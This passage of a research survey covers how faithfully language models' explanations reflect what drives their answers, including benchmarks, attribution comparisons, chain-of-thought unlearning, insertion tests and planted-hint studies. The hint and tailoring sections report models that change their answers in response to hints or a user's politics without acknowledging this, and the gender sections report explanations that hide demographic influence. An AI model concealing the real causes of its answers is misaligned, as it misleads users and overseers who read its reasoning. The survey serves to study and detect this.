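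The researchers explained five models. They trained DeBERTa-v3, T5 and a small version of Qwen-2.5 on texts from the benchmark, and gave Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o only instructions. The explanation methods could learn from 500 further texts, which came without counterfactuals.

### Error distance and order-faithfulness

LIBERTy's error distance is the mean of the three distances from the restaurant benchmark. Its order-faithfulness score compares two concept changes made to the same text. Let $d$ be the difference between their true effects and $m$ the difference between the explanation's estimates, each with one entry for each of $K$ classes. Then

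$$\text{OF}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{sign}(d_k)=\text{sign}(m_k)\big],$$

which is the share of classes for which the explanation puts the two changes in the right order. The final score averages this over texts and pairs of changes.

An invented applicant illustrates both scores. One change cuts her work experience and the other changes her gender.

| Change in probability | Not recommended | Potential hire | Recommended |
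|---|---|---|---|
| True effect of less experience | +0.30 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| True effect of gender | +0.05 | +0.05 | −0.10 |
| True difference | +0.25 | −0.15 | −0.10 |
| Explanation: less experience | +0.60 | −0.50 | −0.10 |
| Explanation: gender | +0.10 | +0.10 | −0.20 |
| Explanation's difference | +0.50 | −0.60 | +0.10 |

The signs of the two difference rows agree in the first two columns but not in the third, so order-faithfulness is 2/3. For the experience change alone, the cosine distance is 0.15, the L2 distance is 0.51 and the norm difference is 0.41, giving an error distance of 0.36. An explanation that doubled every true effect would have perfect order-faithfulness but an error distance of 0.25 for the same change.

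Many global explanations only rank the concepts. For these, the researchers add up the sizes of each concept's population effects over all classes, rank the concepts by that total, and check how many pairs of concepts the explanation puts in the same order.

### Which explanations came closest

The best-performing method was a version of matching that measures how similar two texts are using the activations of a DeBERTa model trained to predict the outcome. To estimate the effect of changing a concept, it finds the three most similar texts that already have the new concept value and averages the explained model's outputs on them. The table averages each method's results over the datasets and models to which it applies.

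| Method | Error distance (low is good) | Order-faithfulness, one text | Order-faithfulness, global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, similarity learned from the task | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Matching on predicted probabilities of concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Matching on predicted concept labels | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Matching, general sentence similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Counterfactuals written by Gemini | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
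| LEACE (disease only) | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| ConceptSHAP | – | – | 0.41 |

Guessing the signs at random would give an order-faithfulness of about 0.5, so on individual texts the best method is only about halfway between guessing and a perfect score. Its average is also helped by one easy case, DeBERTa, which is the same type of network that measures the similarity. The error distance was 0.16 for DeBERTa but 0.48 for GPT-4o. The true top three concepts for GPT-4o's verdicts on CVs were work experience, education and race, but the best method listed age instead of race.

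LEACE and ConceptSHAP did no better than guessing on at least one measure. LEACE erases a concept from a model's activations. The researchers describe fitting it to activations from the last layer but applying it at the first, the embedding layer, which may have hurt its performance. ConceptSHAP was designed to measure each concept's share of the accuracy that a whole set of concepts preserves, rather than its causal effect.

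Gemini's counterfactuals did poorly in LIBERTy, whereas language models' counterfactuals did well on restaurant reviews. Toker and colleagues suggest that the models did well on the reviews because they edit a short review much as a person would, and human edits were the standard. In LIBERTy, Gemini has to guess how a change in gender affects education, while matching uses real output from the equations. The choice of prompt does not explain the gap, since even the prompt with the lowest average error of the four they tried on CVs scored only 0.54.

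This reversal is a reason to be cautious about both benchmarks. A lender with thousands of past applications is in a position much like LIBERTy's and could try matching, but a researcher with a handful of texts would have too few to find good matches.

### How much each concept moved the models

The same pairs also show how strongly each model responds to a concept, independently of any explanation. For each pair, Toker and colleagues add up the absolute changes in the class probabilities, then average these totals. The last row below gives the concept's effect on the correct grade according to the equations.

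| CV data | Race | Gender | Age | Education | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.715 | 0.432 | 0.613 | 1.297 | 0.285 |
| T5 | 0.742 | 0.398 | 0.513 | 1.143 | 0.168 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.522 | 0.361 | 0.503 | 0.799 | 0.756 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.374 | 0.283 | 0.397 | 0.437 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4o | 0.417 | 0.208 | 0.355 | 0.679 | 0.727 |
| Correct grade | 0.636 | 0.369 | 0.913 | 1.357 | 0.866 |

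The researchers report that proprietary models are markedly less sensitive to demographic concepts, and think this is likely because developers tried to reduce bias after the initial training. GPT-4o has the lowest figure for gender, even though it was instructed to use demographic information.

However, the evidence for that cause is weak. GPT-4o is the only proprietary model of the five. It is about half as sensitive to gender as DeBERTa, but it is also about half as sensitive to education. In these equations, gender affects the correct grade only through education and its consequences, so a weak response to education would lower the gender figure even without any special treatment of gender. On the nurse interviews, GPT-4o was the most sensitive of the five models to race, at 0.724, compared with 0.484 for the correct answer.

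### What the reference effects depend on

LIBERTy's texts are synthetic. Toker and colleagues argue that the texts need not reproduce the real world, because faithfulness concerns the explained model, and that models increasingly read machine-written text anyway. They also had 13 annotators check samples. The annotators found 94% of the intended concept values in the texts, but only 85% in the CVs, and rated the pairs 4.44 out of 5 for how plausible they were as two versions of one person's text. This is a good defence of the measured effects, but it does not show that the method that works best on GPT-4o's prose will also work best on real applicants' prose.

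A more serious worry is that GPT-4o may change more than the chosen concept. In one published pair, a digital marketer's socioeconomic background changes from low to medium, but the second statement also adds that she has led teams and has a proven record of results, a change that none of the equations specifies. The researchers can reply that the effect is still exact because GPT-4o is part of the process by definition, but it is then the effect of social class as GPT-4o writes about it. A recruiter would want to know whether the model being explained responded to her background or to her leadership.

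Rewording an input without changing its meaning can change a model's answer, and this can be mistaken for the effect of a concept. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers to 919 medical questions when they swapped the patient's gender and 14.1% when they paraphrased one sentence, a difference that was not statistically significant. When they compared the results of an earlier study of medical models with those from paraphrases of similar size, only 5 of 120 tests still showed a significant effect. The same approach found a clear gender bias in models that predict people's occupations from biographies.

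LIBERTy's sensitivity figures have no such baseline, and because they add up absolute changes, random increases and decreases do not cancel out. Llama-3.1's sensitivity on the nurse interviews ranged from 0.208 to 0.227 across all seven concepts, which looks more like a general response to rewording than seven separate effects. Population effects are safer because they keep the sign of each change, so random changes can cancel out.

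Two papers check whether rewriting a text to change one concept has also changed others. *RATE* (2024), which studies models that score chatbot replies, rewrites a text to change one attribute, then rewrites it again to change that attribute back. If the score does not return to its original level, the rewriting has altered something else. In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026), Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues discard a rewritten text if more than one or two other concepts have changed.

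The researchers also choose the causal graph. The education equation puts race on a single scale from Black (0) through Hispanic and White to Asian (3), with each step counting as much as being a man. Toker and colleagues do not claim that their graphs describe society, and they do not need realistic graphs to compare explanation methods. Measuring a concept's effect on a real population does require a realistic graph, and Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, point out that no automatic check can confirm that a graph is realistic. They studied a classifier that judges whether faces are attractive. For young women without makeup whom it had judged unattractive, the estimated probability that makeup would change the verdict was 0.41 under a graph in which makeup also alters the apparent shape of the nose and eyebrows, and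 0.35 under one in which it does not.

These scores cover only the listed concepts, so an explanation could rank LIBERTy's eight CV concepts perfectly even if the model relied mainly on a ninth. A method that ranks the listed concepts in the wrong order still fails, so the benchmark can identify bad methods, but a perfect score doesn't show that an explanation is complete.

Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues ask the explained model to propose concepts that distinguish its verdicts, rather than using a fixed list. They then estimate a causal graph from the model's own labels for those concepts. They tried this on LIBERTy's disease texts, among others. No true graph exists to compare with theirs, so they check whether the direct causes of each concept or verdict in their graph predict it better than other sets of concepts do. The labels are also a kind of self-report, and a model may label a symptom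 as important without using it in the diagnosis.

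## Whether a free-text explanation and the answer depend on the same things

A free-text explanation may not name any concept that a researcher could change in the input. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) proposed a weaker check that works for any free-text explanation. If an explanation reflects how a model reached its answer, noise that disrupts either the explanation or the answer should disrupt both, and both should depend on the same parts of the input.

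They first showed why sufficiency is a poor test for free text. For highlighted words, the test is whether those words alone preserve the prediction. The equivalent for free text is to give a second model the explanation without the question. In one example, the question is what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, and the options are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The human-written explanation is that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time. Anyone who reads only that explanation and the options has to guess what the question was.

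Wiegreffe and colleagues trained some models on human explanations alone and others on explanations together with the questions. In two versions of a commonsense quiz, leaving out the question lowered accuracy from 90% to 85% and from 81% to 69%. Accuracy fell only 1 point on a dataset of sentence pairs, whose annotators were told to write self-contained explanations. An explanation can therefore fail this test simply because its writer expected people to read it with the question.

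### Whether noise and deletions affect both

The researchers trained T5-Base, a small language model, to write an answer followed by an explanation. They worried that such a model might learn to answer questions and to imitate human explanations as two separate skills. They tested for this in two ways.

The first test, robustness equivalence, has four steps:

1. Add random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to the vectors that represent the input words.
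2. Count how many answers change.
3. Measure the quality of the explanations that the model writes from the noisy input.
4. Repeat with more noise, and compare the levels at which answers and explanations break down.

They measured quality by how much an explanation helps another model find the correct answer:

$$\text{quality}=\text{accuracy}(\text{question and explanation})-\text{accuracy}(\text{question alone}).$$

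If the answers got worse while the explanations stayed good, or the reverse, the two could not be closely linked. In one version of the quiz, accuracy fell most steeply between variances of 15 and 20, and explanation quality was lowest at 20. The other datasets gave similar results, so the model passed this test.

The sample outputs suggest a less interesting reason for this. With noise of variance 15, the model still wrote a sensible sentence about having fun. At 20 it produced fragments such as "a hamburger is a hamburger", and at 30 it repeated the word "indigestion". Noise that strong stops the model from writing anything sensible, so it would probably ruin even two unrelated skills at about the same variance.

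Feature importance agreement is a more specific test. The researchers used gradients to score how much each input word affected the answer and how much it affected the explanation. They then deleted the 10%, 20% or 30% of words that mattered most for the explanation, retrained the model on the shortened texts, and measured how accurately it answered. They also did the reverse, deleting the words that mattered most for the answer and measuring the quality of the explanations. On all three datasets, both kinds of deletion hurt performance more than deleting random words did.

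Random deletion is a useful but weak control, because answering the hamburger question and writing a sentence about it both require "hamburger" and "friends" but not "the". The answer and explanation would probably show this much agreement even if the model used separate skills to produce them. Wiegreffe and colleagues describe both properties as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

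Both tests rely on the quality score, which Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *FRAME*, examined separately. They set three requirements for scores of this kind:

- An "explanation" that only repeats the model's answer should get the highest score, because nothing else indicates the answer so clearly.
- Rewording an explanation should leave its score unchanged, but changing its meaning should not.
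- The score for a repeated answer should not depend on how accurate the explained model is.

Of the four versions Chan and colleagues compared, the one used by Wiegreffe and colleagues responded best to changes in meaning. On the sentence pairs, however, it gave an explanation that repeated the answer a score of −1.7, no better than no explanation. Its score for such explanations also differed by 20 to 28 points between questions the explained model got right and those it got wrong. Chan and colleagues blamed pretraining, because it is hard to isolate what an explanation adds when the scoring model has already learned a lot about the task. They proposed using scoring models that start from random weights and learn to predict the explained model's answers. This reduced the difference to between 2 and 6 points, but on the quiz it made the score much less sensitive to changes in meaning.

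They also pointed out that the highest-scoring explanation just repeats the answer, so it contains almost no information about the model's reasoning. Using a better model to score the explanations cannot remove this limitation.

### Comparing the words behind the answer and the explanation

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, avoided both retraining and the quality score. Their measure, CC-SHAP, compares two feature attributions, one for the answer and one for the explanation. Both attributions consist of Shapley values. If $\phi_j$ is the Shapley value of input word $j$ for one output word, its share is

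$$r_j=\frac{\phi_j}{\sum_i|\phi_i|}.$$

CC-SHAP averages these shares over all the words in the model's explanation, then takes the cosine similarity between those averages and the answer's shares. The score ranges from −1 to 1.

Suppose a job application consists of the three words "experienced female driver". The model answers "qualified" and explains its answer with "long experience". The figures in the table are invented.

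| Input word | Shapley value for the answer | Share for the answer | Share for "long" | Share for "experience" | Average for the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| experienced | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| female | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.00 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| driver | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.15 |

The cosine similarity between the "Share for the answer" column and the last column is 0.75. If "female" had contributed nothing to the answer, the similarity would have been almost exactly 1. The score correctly falls when gender affects the answer but not the explanation, but 0.75 still seems high for an explanation that leaves out so much.

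A more serious problem is that the shares indicate which input words led the model to write the explanation, not which ones the explanation mentions. A model might have learned to justify hiring women by praising their experience. The word "female" would then contribute to both the answer and the phrase "long experience", and the score could be the maximum of 1 even though the explanation leaves out the role of gender. CC-SHAP also doesn't depend on what the explanation means, so "gender decided it" and "gender played no part" could get the same score.

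Parcalabescu and Frank tested 11 models, including versions of LLaMA 2, Mistral and Falcon, on five tasks with 100 examples each. The average scores ranged from −0.37 to 0.35, and most were close to zero. The chat versions of LLaMA 2 and Mistral generally scored higher than the base versions.

*Benchmarking Faithfulness* makes a similar comparison for models that answer questions about images. It calculates comprehensiveness and sufficiency for the answer by removing or keeping the input features that mattered most for writing the explanation. As with highlighted words, comprehensiveness should be high and sufficiency low. If the words that led the model to write "long experience" also led it to answer "qualified", removing them should lower its confidence in that answer.

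The thesis tests these measures on a model in which one part answers and another explains. The explaining part normally receives the question and answer as text, along with internal features from the answering part. Without those features, it can only invent a justification, so this version should be the least faithful. Similarity between word attributions was scored from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means that the attributions are unrelated. On image-and-sentence pairs, the version without internal features did score lowest, at 0.45, compared with 0.65 for a version that received only the internal features. On questions about images, however, the version without internal features scored 0.60 and the features-only version scored 0.49. The version without internal features also had the best sufficiency for words on both datasets. Unless the researcher was wrong about which version is less faithful, these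 measures do not reliably show which model explains itself better.

Two processes can differ even when their attributions agree perfectly. In an example adapted from the thesis, two programs each receive a pair of numbers. One outputs the second number, and the other outputs 1 if the second number is nonzero and −1 if it is zero. Both outputs depend only on the second number, but the programs compute different functions of it.

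Errors in the attribution method also affect all these scores. An input of 100 tokens has about $10^{30}$ possible subsets, and CC-SHAP estimates the Shapley values from a random sample of 201. Random errors make matching attributions look different, which may be one reason why the average scores were so close to zero. Systematic errors can raise the scores by making different attributions look alike. For example, guided backpropagation produced nearly the same map when Adebayo and colleagues randomized every weight in a network. It would probably also produce similar maps for an answer and an unrelated explanation. To guard against this, Wiegreffe and colleagues first checked with ROAR that their gradients identified important words better than chance. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* assumes that attribution methods are reliable.

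### Text that describes a table of scores

Free text is easier to check when a language model writes it from a feature attribution, because researchers can compare each statement with the scores. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, gave language models the four most important features behind a prediction, with their Shapley values, and had the models explain the prediction in about ten sentences. The predictions came from small models for football awards, credit risk and student results. GPT-4o then extracted from the text each feature's rank, whether the feature raised or lowered the prediction, and its value if the text gave one.

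Each faithfulness score is the share of extracted ranks, signs or values that match the table. Suppose the table lists goals first with a positive effect and shots second with a negative one. If the text describes shots as mattering most and lowering the chance of an award, and goals as raising it, both signs are right and both ranks are wrong, so the sign score is 1 and the rank score is 0.

The researchers checked the extraction by shuffling the Shapley values before a model wrote the text. Using GPT-4o's extractions, they found errors in all 60 of these texts and wrongly flagged only 1 of 53 correct texts written by people. In the main experiment, four language models of the time got at least 82% of the ranks and at least 96% of the signs and values right.

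The language models did much worse when the table was implausible. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues reversed the order of the features and flipped every sign, then compared the texts with the original table. If the models had described the altered table as accurately as the original ones, only about 4% of the signs in the texts would have matched the original table. But 15–31% matched, so the models had often changed an implausible sign back to a plausible one. In the student data, they did this most often for a student's past failures. An auditor may need to see a wrong-looking sign, because it can reveal a flaw in the prediction model.

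A perfect match shows only that the text is faithful to the table. The researchers assume that the table is faithful to the prediction model, so any errors in the Shapley values carry over to the text. The texts also give reasons that are not in the table, such as that a team's many fouls counted against it because people dislike aggressive play. Readers can judge whether these reasons are plausible, but cannot check them against the scores.

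### Changing the reasoning text

A chain of thought comes before the answer, so researchers can change it and see whether the answer changes too. Parcalabescu and Frank describe four tests of this kind that Lanham and colleagues introduced in 2023:

- **Early answering:** cut the reasoning short and have the model answer.
- **Adding mistakes:** insert an error, then have the model continue the reasoning from there.
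- **Paraphrasing:** reword the beginning, then have the model continue.
- **Filler tokens:** replace the reasoning with dots.

In every test except the paraphrasing test, an unchanged answer counts as a sign of unfaithfulness. In one example, a model calculates 3! (3 factorial) as 1 × 2 × 3 = 6. A researcher changes the 6 to 8, and the model still answers 6, so it has ignored the text.

Inserting an error into a model's written reasoning and checking whether the answer changes tests what Siegel and colleagues call causal faithfulness, which requires the answer to depend on the text. It is a poor test of whether the text describes the model's reasoning. A model may compute 3! internally by multiplying the numbers, just as it wrote, and fail the test because it ignores the inserted error and still answers 6. Another model might copy its answer from the last line of any text it is given, and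 it would pass even if its original written reasoning was invented.

Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, remove the information from the model instead of the text. Suppose a model says that chocolate will melt before a candle in a hot car, and one sentence of its reasoning is "Chocolate melts at about 34 degrees." The method has four steps:

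1. Adjust some of the model's weights so that it becomes less likely to write that sentence. The training targets only content words such as "chocolate" and "melts", so that the model doesn't lose its ability to write reasoning in general.
2. Check that the sentence has become less likely, that the answers to 20 other questions have mostly stayed the same, and that general knowledge is intact.
3. Ask the original question again and have the model answer directly, without writing any reasoning.
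4. Restore the original weights and repeat for every other sentence.

If $M$ is the original model, $M_i$ the model after unlearning sentence $i$, and $y$ the original answer, the importance of that sentence is

$$p(y\mid M)-p(y\mid M_i).$$

If the probability of "chocolate" falls from 0.90 to 0.35, the sentence scores 0.55. The researchers call a whole chain of thought faithful if unlearning any one of its sentences changes the model's answer.

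The experiments used multiple-choice questions and four models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters. Unlearning changed the answer for 22–71% of the chains of thought, depending on the model and dataset, while adding mistakes changed it for 16–65%. When the answer changed and the model then wrote new reasoning, that reasoning usually supported a different answer too. A sentence's importance correlated only weakly (0.15) with people's ratings of how well it supported the answer.

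Some answers may have changed because the unlearning damaged something else. Unlearning a sentence left about 95–99% of the answers to other questions unchanged. A chain of thought has about five sentences, so if unlearning each one had a 3% chance of changing the answer by accident, about 14% of chains would wrongly count as faithful. The measured rates are well above that, but the target question is probably more vulnerable than the others because it shares a subject with the unlearned sentence. Unlearning related facts that the model had not mentioned would be a better control.

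Tutek and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound. An answer that stays the same may mean that the reasoning was unfaithful, that the unlearning failed, or that the model had another route to the same answer. The test also applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without written reasoning, so it excludes the problems where the chain of thought matters most, which are those the model can solve only by writing out its reasoning.

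A newer study, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025), applied both approaches to Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models. It used cases in which a hint had changed the model's answer but the model's reasoning did not mention the hint. For Llama-3.2-3B, unlearning a sentence of the reasoning changed the answer in at least half of the testable cases, and replacing the reasoning with dots changed it in up to 60% of cases. Gemma-3-4B was more sensitive to the dots and less sensitive to unlearning. Replacing the reasoning with dots tests whether the answer depends on the written text, while unlearning tests whether it depends on the knowledge expressed in that text. Models can differ in which of these they depend on more heavily.

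### The self-consistency objection

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that tests like these do not measure faithfulness. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A faithful explanation reflects the process inside the model that produced the answer.
2. The tests change an input or a reasoning text and compare the model's outputs, without examining its weights or activations.
3. Different internal processes can produce the same outputs.
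4. Therefore, consistent outputs do not show that an explanation is faithful.

They say the tests measure self-consistency, which they consider necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. In support of the third premise, they point out that the answer and the explanation might come from separate parameters, and that a deceptive model could stay consistent. A good result is also always provisional, because the next change to the input may reveal an inconsistency. They compare this to a police officer who has to question a suspect for hours, whereas a lie detector would use signals that are harder to suppress. They accept that CC-SHAP also measures only self-consistency.

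The argument is valid, but its first premise is too strong for some explanations. "Being a woman raised Clara's score by 0.16" is a claim only about how the output depends on the input, so changing the gender and comparing outputs tests it directly. The argument still applies to robustness equivalence and CC-SHAP, because neither compares the model's behaviour with what the explanation claims. It also still applies to claims about the reasoning itself, such as "I first ruled out the other two options".

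*Benchmarking Faithfulness* concedes that similar attributions for the answer and the explanation prove nothing in a single case, but conjectures that similarity across a large set of difficult tasks justifies treating the explanations as faithful. That seems doubtful for models trained on human explanations. People tend to mention the words that determine the correct answer, so a model could learn to use those words both to answer and to explain, without its explanations describing how it answers.

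Tutek and colleagues accept the objection to tests that change only the text, because a model can recover the missing information from its weights. They say such tests measure contextual faithfulness, while unlearning measures parametric faithfulness. This is the best of the three replies, because unlearning changes the weights themselves, so the second premise is not true of it. Unlearning can show that an answer depended on the information in a sentence, but not that the model reasoned through its sentences in the order it wrote them.

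## Whether the text mentions what changed the answer

Unlearning and measures such as CC-SHAP do not check whether the reasons an explanation gives caused the answer. Researchers rarely know what caused an answer, but they can create a cause by changing the input. If adding a word changes the answer, that word helped cause the new answer, and a faithful explanation should mention the word.

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, made this into the counterfactual test:

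1. Insert a word or short phrase into the input so that the model's answer changes.
2. Have the model explain its new answer.
3. Count the explanation as unfaithful if it mentions none of the inserted words.

In one of their examples, a model compares a description of a man in a black suit playing an instrument in an orchestra with the sentence "A tall person in a suit". The model answers that the second sentence may or may not be true, since not all men are tall. When the researchers insert "blue" before "suit", the model switches to "contradiction", which is reasonable because the man's suit is black. But its explanation, "A man is not a tall person", doesn't mention the colour.

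Atanasova and colleagues trained small T5 models to answer and explain. For each text, they tried inserting 16 random adjectives or adverbs, then another 16 insertions from a network trained to write them. For 31–37% of sentence pairs and 49–59% of commonsense questions, at least one insertion changed the answer without appearing in the explanation. Trying more insertions would raise these figures, so they do not estimate how many explanations are false. An inserted word might also change the answer indirectly, by making the model focus on another part of the input. The researchers think an explanation should mention the word even then.

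### Explanations that mention everything

A model can pass the counterfactual test by repeating its whole input. In the orchestra example, it could explain its answer with "The man has a black suit, a white shirt and a black bowtie, and the tall person has a blue suit." This contains "blue", so it passes, but a reader cannot tell which details mattered. Siegel and colleagues pointed out this loophole in 2024 and found a milder version of it in practice. Llama 2 models had their lowest unfaithfulness rates, 24–32%, on a commonsense quiz, because their long explanations repeated much of the question. The explanations mentioned inserted words almost as often when those words hardly affected the answer as when they changed it.

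The test also ignores the size of a change. Raising an answer's probability from 49% to 51% can count as a change of answer, while raising it from 1% to 49% does not. Siegel and colleagues therefore proposed the correlational counterfactual test (CCT), which compares impact with mention over many insertions:

$$\text{CCT}=\text{corr}(\mathcal I,\mathcal M),\qquad \mathcal I=\tfrac12\sum_k\big|p_k(x')-p_k(x)\big|.$$

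Here $p_k(x)$ is the probability of answer $k$ for the original input and $p_k(x')$ is its probability after the insertion. $\mathcal M$ is 1 if the explanation mentions the inserted word and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a hiring model gives an applicant a 0.30 probability of being qualified, and a researcher tries four insertions, one at a time. The table compares three invented models that give the same verdicts but explain them differently.

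| Inserted word | New probability | Impact | Model A mentions it | Model B mentions it | Model C mentions it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| award-winning | 0.90 | 0.60 | yes | yes | yes |
| female | 0.70 | 0.40 | no | yes | yes |
| local | 0.40 | 0.10 | yes | no | yes |
| quiet | 0.20 | 0.10 | no | no | yes |

Only "award-winning" and "female" change the verdict. Model A mentions one of them, so its unfaithfulness on the original test is 50%, while B and C score 0%. The correlation is 0.24 for A and 0.94 for B. It is undefined for C because C's mentions never vary. In the real experiments, the largest Llama 2 model scored 0.41 on sentence pairs but only 0.08 on the commonsense quiz when it explained its answers afterwards.

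*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness of LLM* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study, covering 75 models from 13 families. It includes a proof that a model can get a perfect score on the original test even if whether it mentions a piece of text is unrelated to how much that text affected its answer. For such a model, the expected correlation between mention and impact is zero.

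The correlation has its own weakness. It is lower when few insertions change the answer, and random insertions seldom do. On one dataset, only 1.4% of them changed the answer of a 72-billion-parameter model. Suppose explanations mention 80% of the insertions that change the answer and 20% of those that do not. If we count impact as yes or no, the correlation is 0.60 when the two kinds are equally common, but 0.15 when insertions that do not change the answer are a hundred times as common. This imbalance favours short explanations, because they mention few of the insertions that have no effect.

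The 2025 study therefore added a measure called F-AUROC. The researchers ask a model for explanations of several lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive". For each length, they plot the share of answer-changing insertions that the explanations mention against the share of other insertions that they mention, then take the area under the curve. A score of 0.5 means that mentions carry no information about whether an insertion changed the answer, and a perfect score is 1. Within each model family, larger models scored higher. The researchers caution that they used everyday commonsense tasks, where a model that answers correctly probably doesn't have to choose between giving its real reasons and giving convincing ones.

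### Planting a suggested answer

Hint tests use a cause that a model might avoid disclosing. A researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then repeats it with a suggested answer, such as one attributed to a professor. If the model switches to the suggested answer, its reasoning should mention the suggestion. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that such cues systematically changed models' answers without appearing in their chains of thought. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought before answering. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

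Young repeated the experiment with 12 open reasoning models and 498 questions, always suggesting a wrong answer. Hints changed the answer to the suggested one in 10,276 cases. Young measured acknowledgment in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the second, any reasoning that contained a telltale phrase, such as "the professor believes", counted as acknowledgment, and three other models judged the rest.

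| Hint | Cases | Claude's judgement | Phrases, then three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question contain an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

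The gap for the professor hint probably arises because a model can mention something without giving it as a reason. The models nearly always named the professor, but in almost half the cases Claude did not classify the reasoning as relying on the professor's opinion.

As judged by Claude, the acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It was 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with the 39% that Chen and colleagues reported for the same model. Young suggests that the difference comes from more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. Rates from different hint studies are therefore not comparable, and the higher figures are not evidence of progress.

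Some of the switches may also have been accidental. Yang and colleagues found that paraphrasing one sentence changed about 14% of DeepSeek-R1's answers to medical questions. If accidental changes were equally common here and a third of them landed on the suggested answer, accidental switches to that answer would occur in nearly 5% of all runs. The earlier-conversation hint appeared to work in only 11% of runs, so more than two fifths of those switches could be accidental. A faithful explanation of an accidental switch would not mention the hint, which might partly explain why this hint has the lowest rate by Claude's judgement.

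The result also depends on which text the reader sees. Young's keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its reasoning and never in its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports the same pattern across 10,506 cases. The reasoning referred to the hint and the answer did not in 55.4% of them, and the reverse happened in 0.5%. Someone who monitors the full reasoning would catch most of the cases that a user who reads only the answer would miss.

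Models that work as agents also meet cues in emails and files. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with evidence of the user's politics. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material such as Slack messages, and it arrived either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call. For these researchers, a mention was not enough. The reasoning had to state an intention to tailor the answer to the user. If $F$ is the share of answers that match the user's preference and $V$ the share of those whose reasoning states the intention, the rate of silent tailoring is

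$$\text{UAR}=F(1-V).$$

For example, if half the answers match and the reasoning states the intention for 60% of those, the rate is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. In all 15 models, $V$ was lower for tool results than for user messages, and lower for raw material than for summaries. The gap between user messages and tool results ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

Telling models to state how each source had shaped the answer narrowed the gap in silent tailoring for seven models and widened it for four. For four of the seven, the narrower gap was little improvement, because it came mainly from silent tailoring becoming more common with user messages.

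### Comparing concept effects with stated reasons

A planted hint tests one cause, which the researcher chose. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, instead test every concept they can find in a question. Their method applies the logic of causal concept effects to free text:

1. GPT-4o lists the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages, and writes new versions with one concept changed or removed.
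2. The explained model answers each version 50 times. The shift in its answers gives the concept's causal effect (CE).
3. GPT-4o judges how often the model's explanations imply that the concept influenced the answer. This is the explanation-implied effect (EE).
4. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two effects across the question's concepts.

If $x_c$ is the question with the concept set to $c$, $V'$ the set of new values and $V$ the same set plus the original value, then

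$$\text{CE}=\frac{1}{|V'|}\sum_{c\in V'}\text{KL}\big(P(Y\mid x_c)\,\Vert\,P(Y\mid x)\big),\qquad \text{EE}=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{c\in V}\Pr[\text{explanation cites the concept}\mid x_c],$$

$$\text{faithfulness}=\text{corr}(\text{CE},\text{EE}).$$

In one example, GPT-3.5 compared a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74 of 100 trials and cited traits, skills and age, but never gender. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time, and again never mentioned gender.

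Another question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale. One asks for help with measurements while the other checks the oven. The question is which man is generally incompetent.

| Concept | GPT-3.5: CE | GPT-3.5: EE | GPT-4o: CE | GPT-4o: EE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| The event they signed up for | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
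| Their wealth | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.00 |

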